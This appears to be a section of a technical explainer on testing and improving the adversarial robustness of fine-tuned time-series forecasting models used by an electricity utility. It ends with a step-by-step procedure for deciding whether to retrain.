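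Replay removed most of the loss in accuracy. It stores some earlier contexts with the model's forecasts for them, and penalises the model during later training if it no longer reproduces those forecasts. With replay, average errors on the four energy series ended between 1.43 and 1.47 for all four models. The small SAMformer was nearly as accurate as the pretrained models, so an operator who plans to retrain regularly may not need a pretrained forecaster. An earlier paper from the same group, *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?*, also questions whether fine-tuned foundation models consistently justify their size on unseen real data.

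Nobody seems to have measured whether a forecaster loses the robustness gained from adversarial training in the same way. It could, because later ordinary fine-tuning does not penalise sensitivity to perturbed inputs. The replay store also needs protection, since false readings in it would affect the weights.

### Why test results don't carry over

Suppose a released model gives two readings weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and fine-tuning changes them to 0.8 and −0.2. The worst perturbation for the released model raises both readings by $\epsilon$ and moves its forecast by $\epsilon$. The same perturbation moves the tuned model's forecast by only $0.6\epsilon$, so an evaluator who reuses it would report a 40% improvement. But raising the first reading and lowering the second by $\epsilon$ still moves the tuned forecast by $\epsilon$, so the worst case has not improved.

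The new search should include a black-box attack, because adversarial training may have made the gradients less informative. A forecaster trained against a weak search could learn to defeat that search without becoming much more stable. Adversarial training doesn't always mask gradients, though. Of the nine image defences that Athalye and colleagues examined, the two without masked gradients both used it.

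Training that protects a model against one disturbance may also give it no protection against another. For example, training on noise could teach a forecaster to weight many readings evenly. Independent errors would then mostly cancel, as in the 100-reading average, but a calibration error shared by every reading would not. The model could score very well on noise tests and still be as vulnerable to a miscalibrated meter as it was before training.

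An attack prepared on public weights may or may not work on a privately tuned copy. Zhang and colleagues report weak transfer, but between quite different models. Djilani and colleagues found that models for tabular data were significantly vulnerable to attacks prepared on other models. The evaluator can measure transfer by applying perturbations found on the released model to the tuned one, then running a new search on the tuned model. A large gap between the two results means keeping the tuned weights secret gives some protection, at least until an attacker can query the model.

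### Deciding whether to retrain

The choice depends on which error is too high and whether different weights could reduce it. The utility can work through these steps:

1. **Test the frozen model in its full pipeline.** If the absolute error stays within what the utility can tolerate under every disturbance it expects, keep the model frozen. A poor robustness ratio alone doesn't justify retraining.
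2. **Look at the clean error.** If forecasts from correct readings are already too inaccurate, compare ordinary fine-tuning with a newer pretrained model and with a small model trained on the utility's own data. Then test the best of them for robustness.
3. **Check whether other data can expose the fault.** A count of reporting substations distinguishes lost data from a closed factory, which no change to the weights can do if the model receives only the total. In that case, treat the input.
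4. **Measure amplification.** Lower the affected readings by 20 megawatts and see how far the forecast moves. If it falls by 20 or less, the model is following its input, and retraining would mainly make it slower to follow real changes. If it falls by 60, adversarial fine-tuning is worth trying. Repeat the comparison with the worst perturbation from a search, since a model can follow a constant shift normally and still amplify a jagged one.
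5. **Check that retraining is possible.** Because of the licence on TimesFM-3's weights, the utility would probably have to switch to a model such as Chronos-2, whose developers have released fine-tuning code. It also needs a training history that it trusts.
6. **Run a short trial.** Train on a mixture of clean and perturbed contexts with replay, and keep the released weights as a fallback. Set the training budget to match the attacker from the frozen test, with a somewhat larger limit in case the utility has underestimated that attacker.
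7. **Compare both models on data that neither has trained on.** Use clean days, real changes in load, faults that were absent from training, the old perturbations and a new search against each model. If $C$ is the increase in clean error and $A$ is the reduction in error under attack, the tuned model has the lower average error only when the share of attacked inputs exceeds $C/(C+A)$.

If the utility expects attacks on fewer inputs than that, it should keep the released weights unless avoiding a single bad forecast is worth a small loss every day. If it adopts the tuned model, it should repeat the tests after each further round of fine-tuning.
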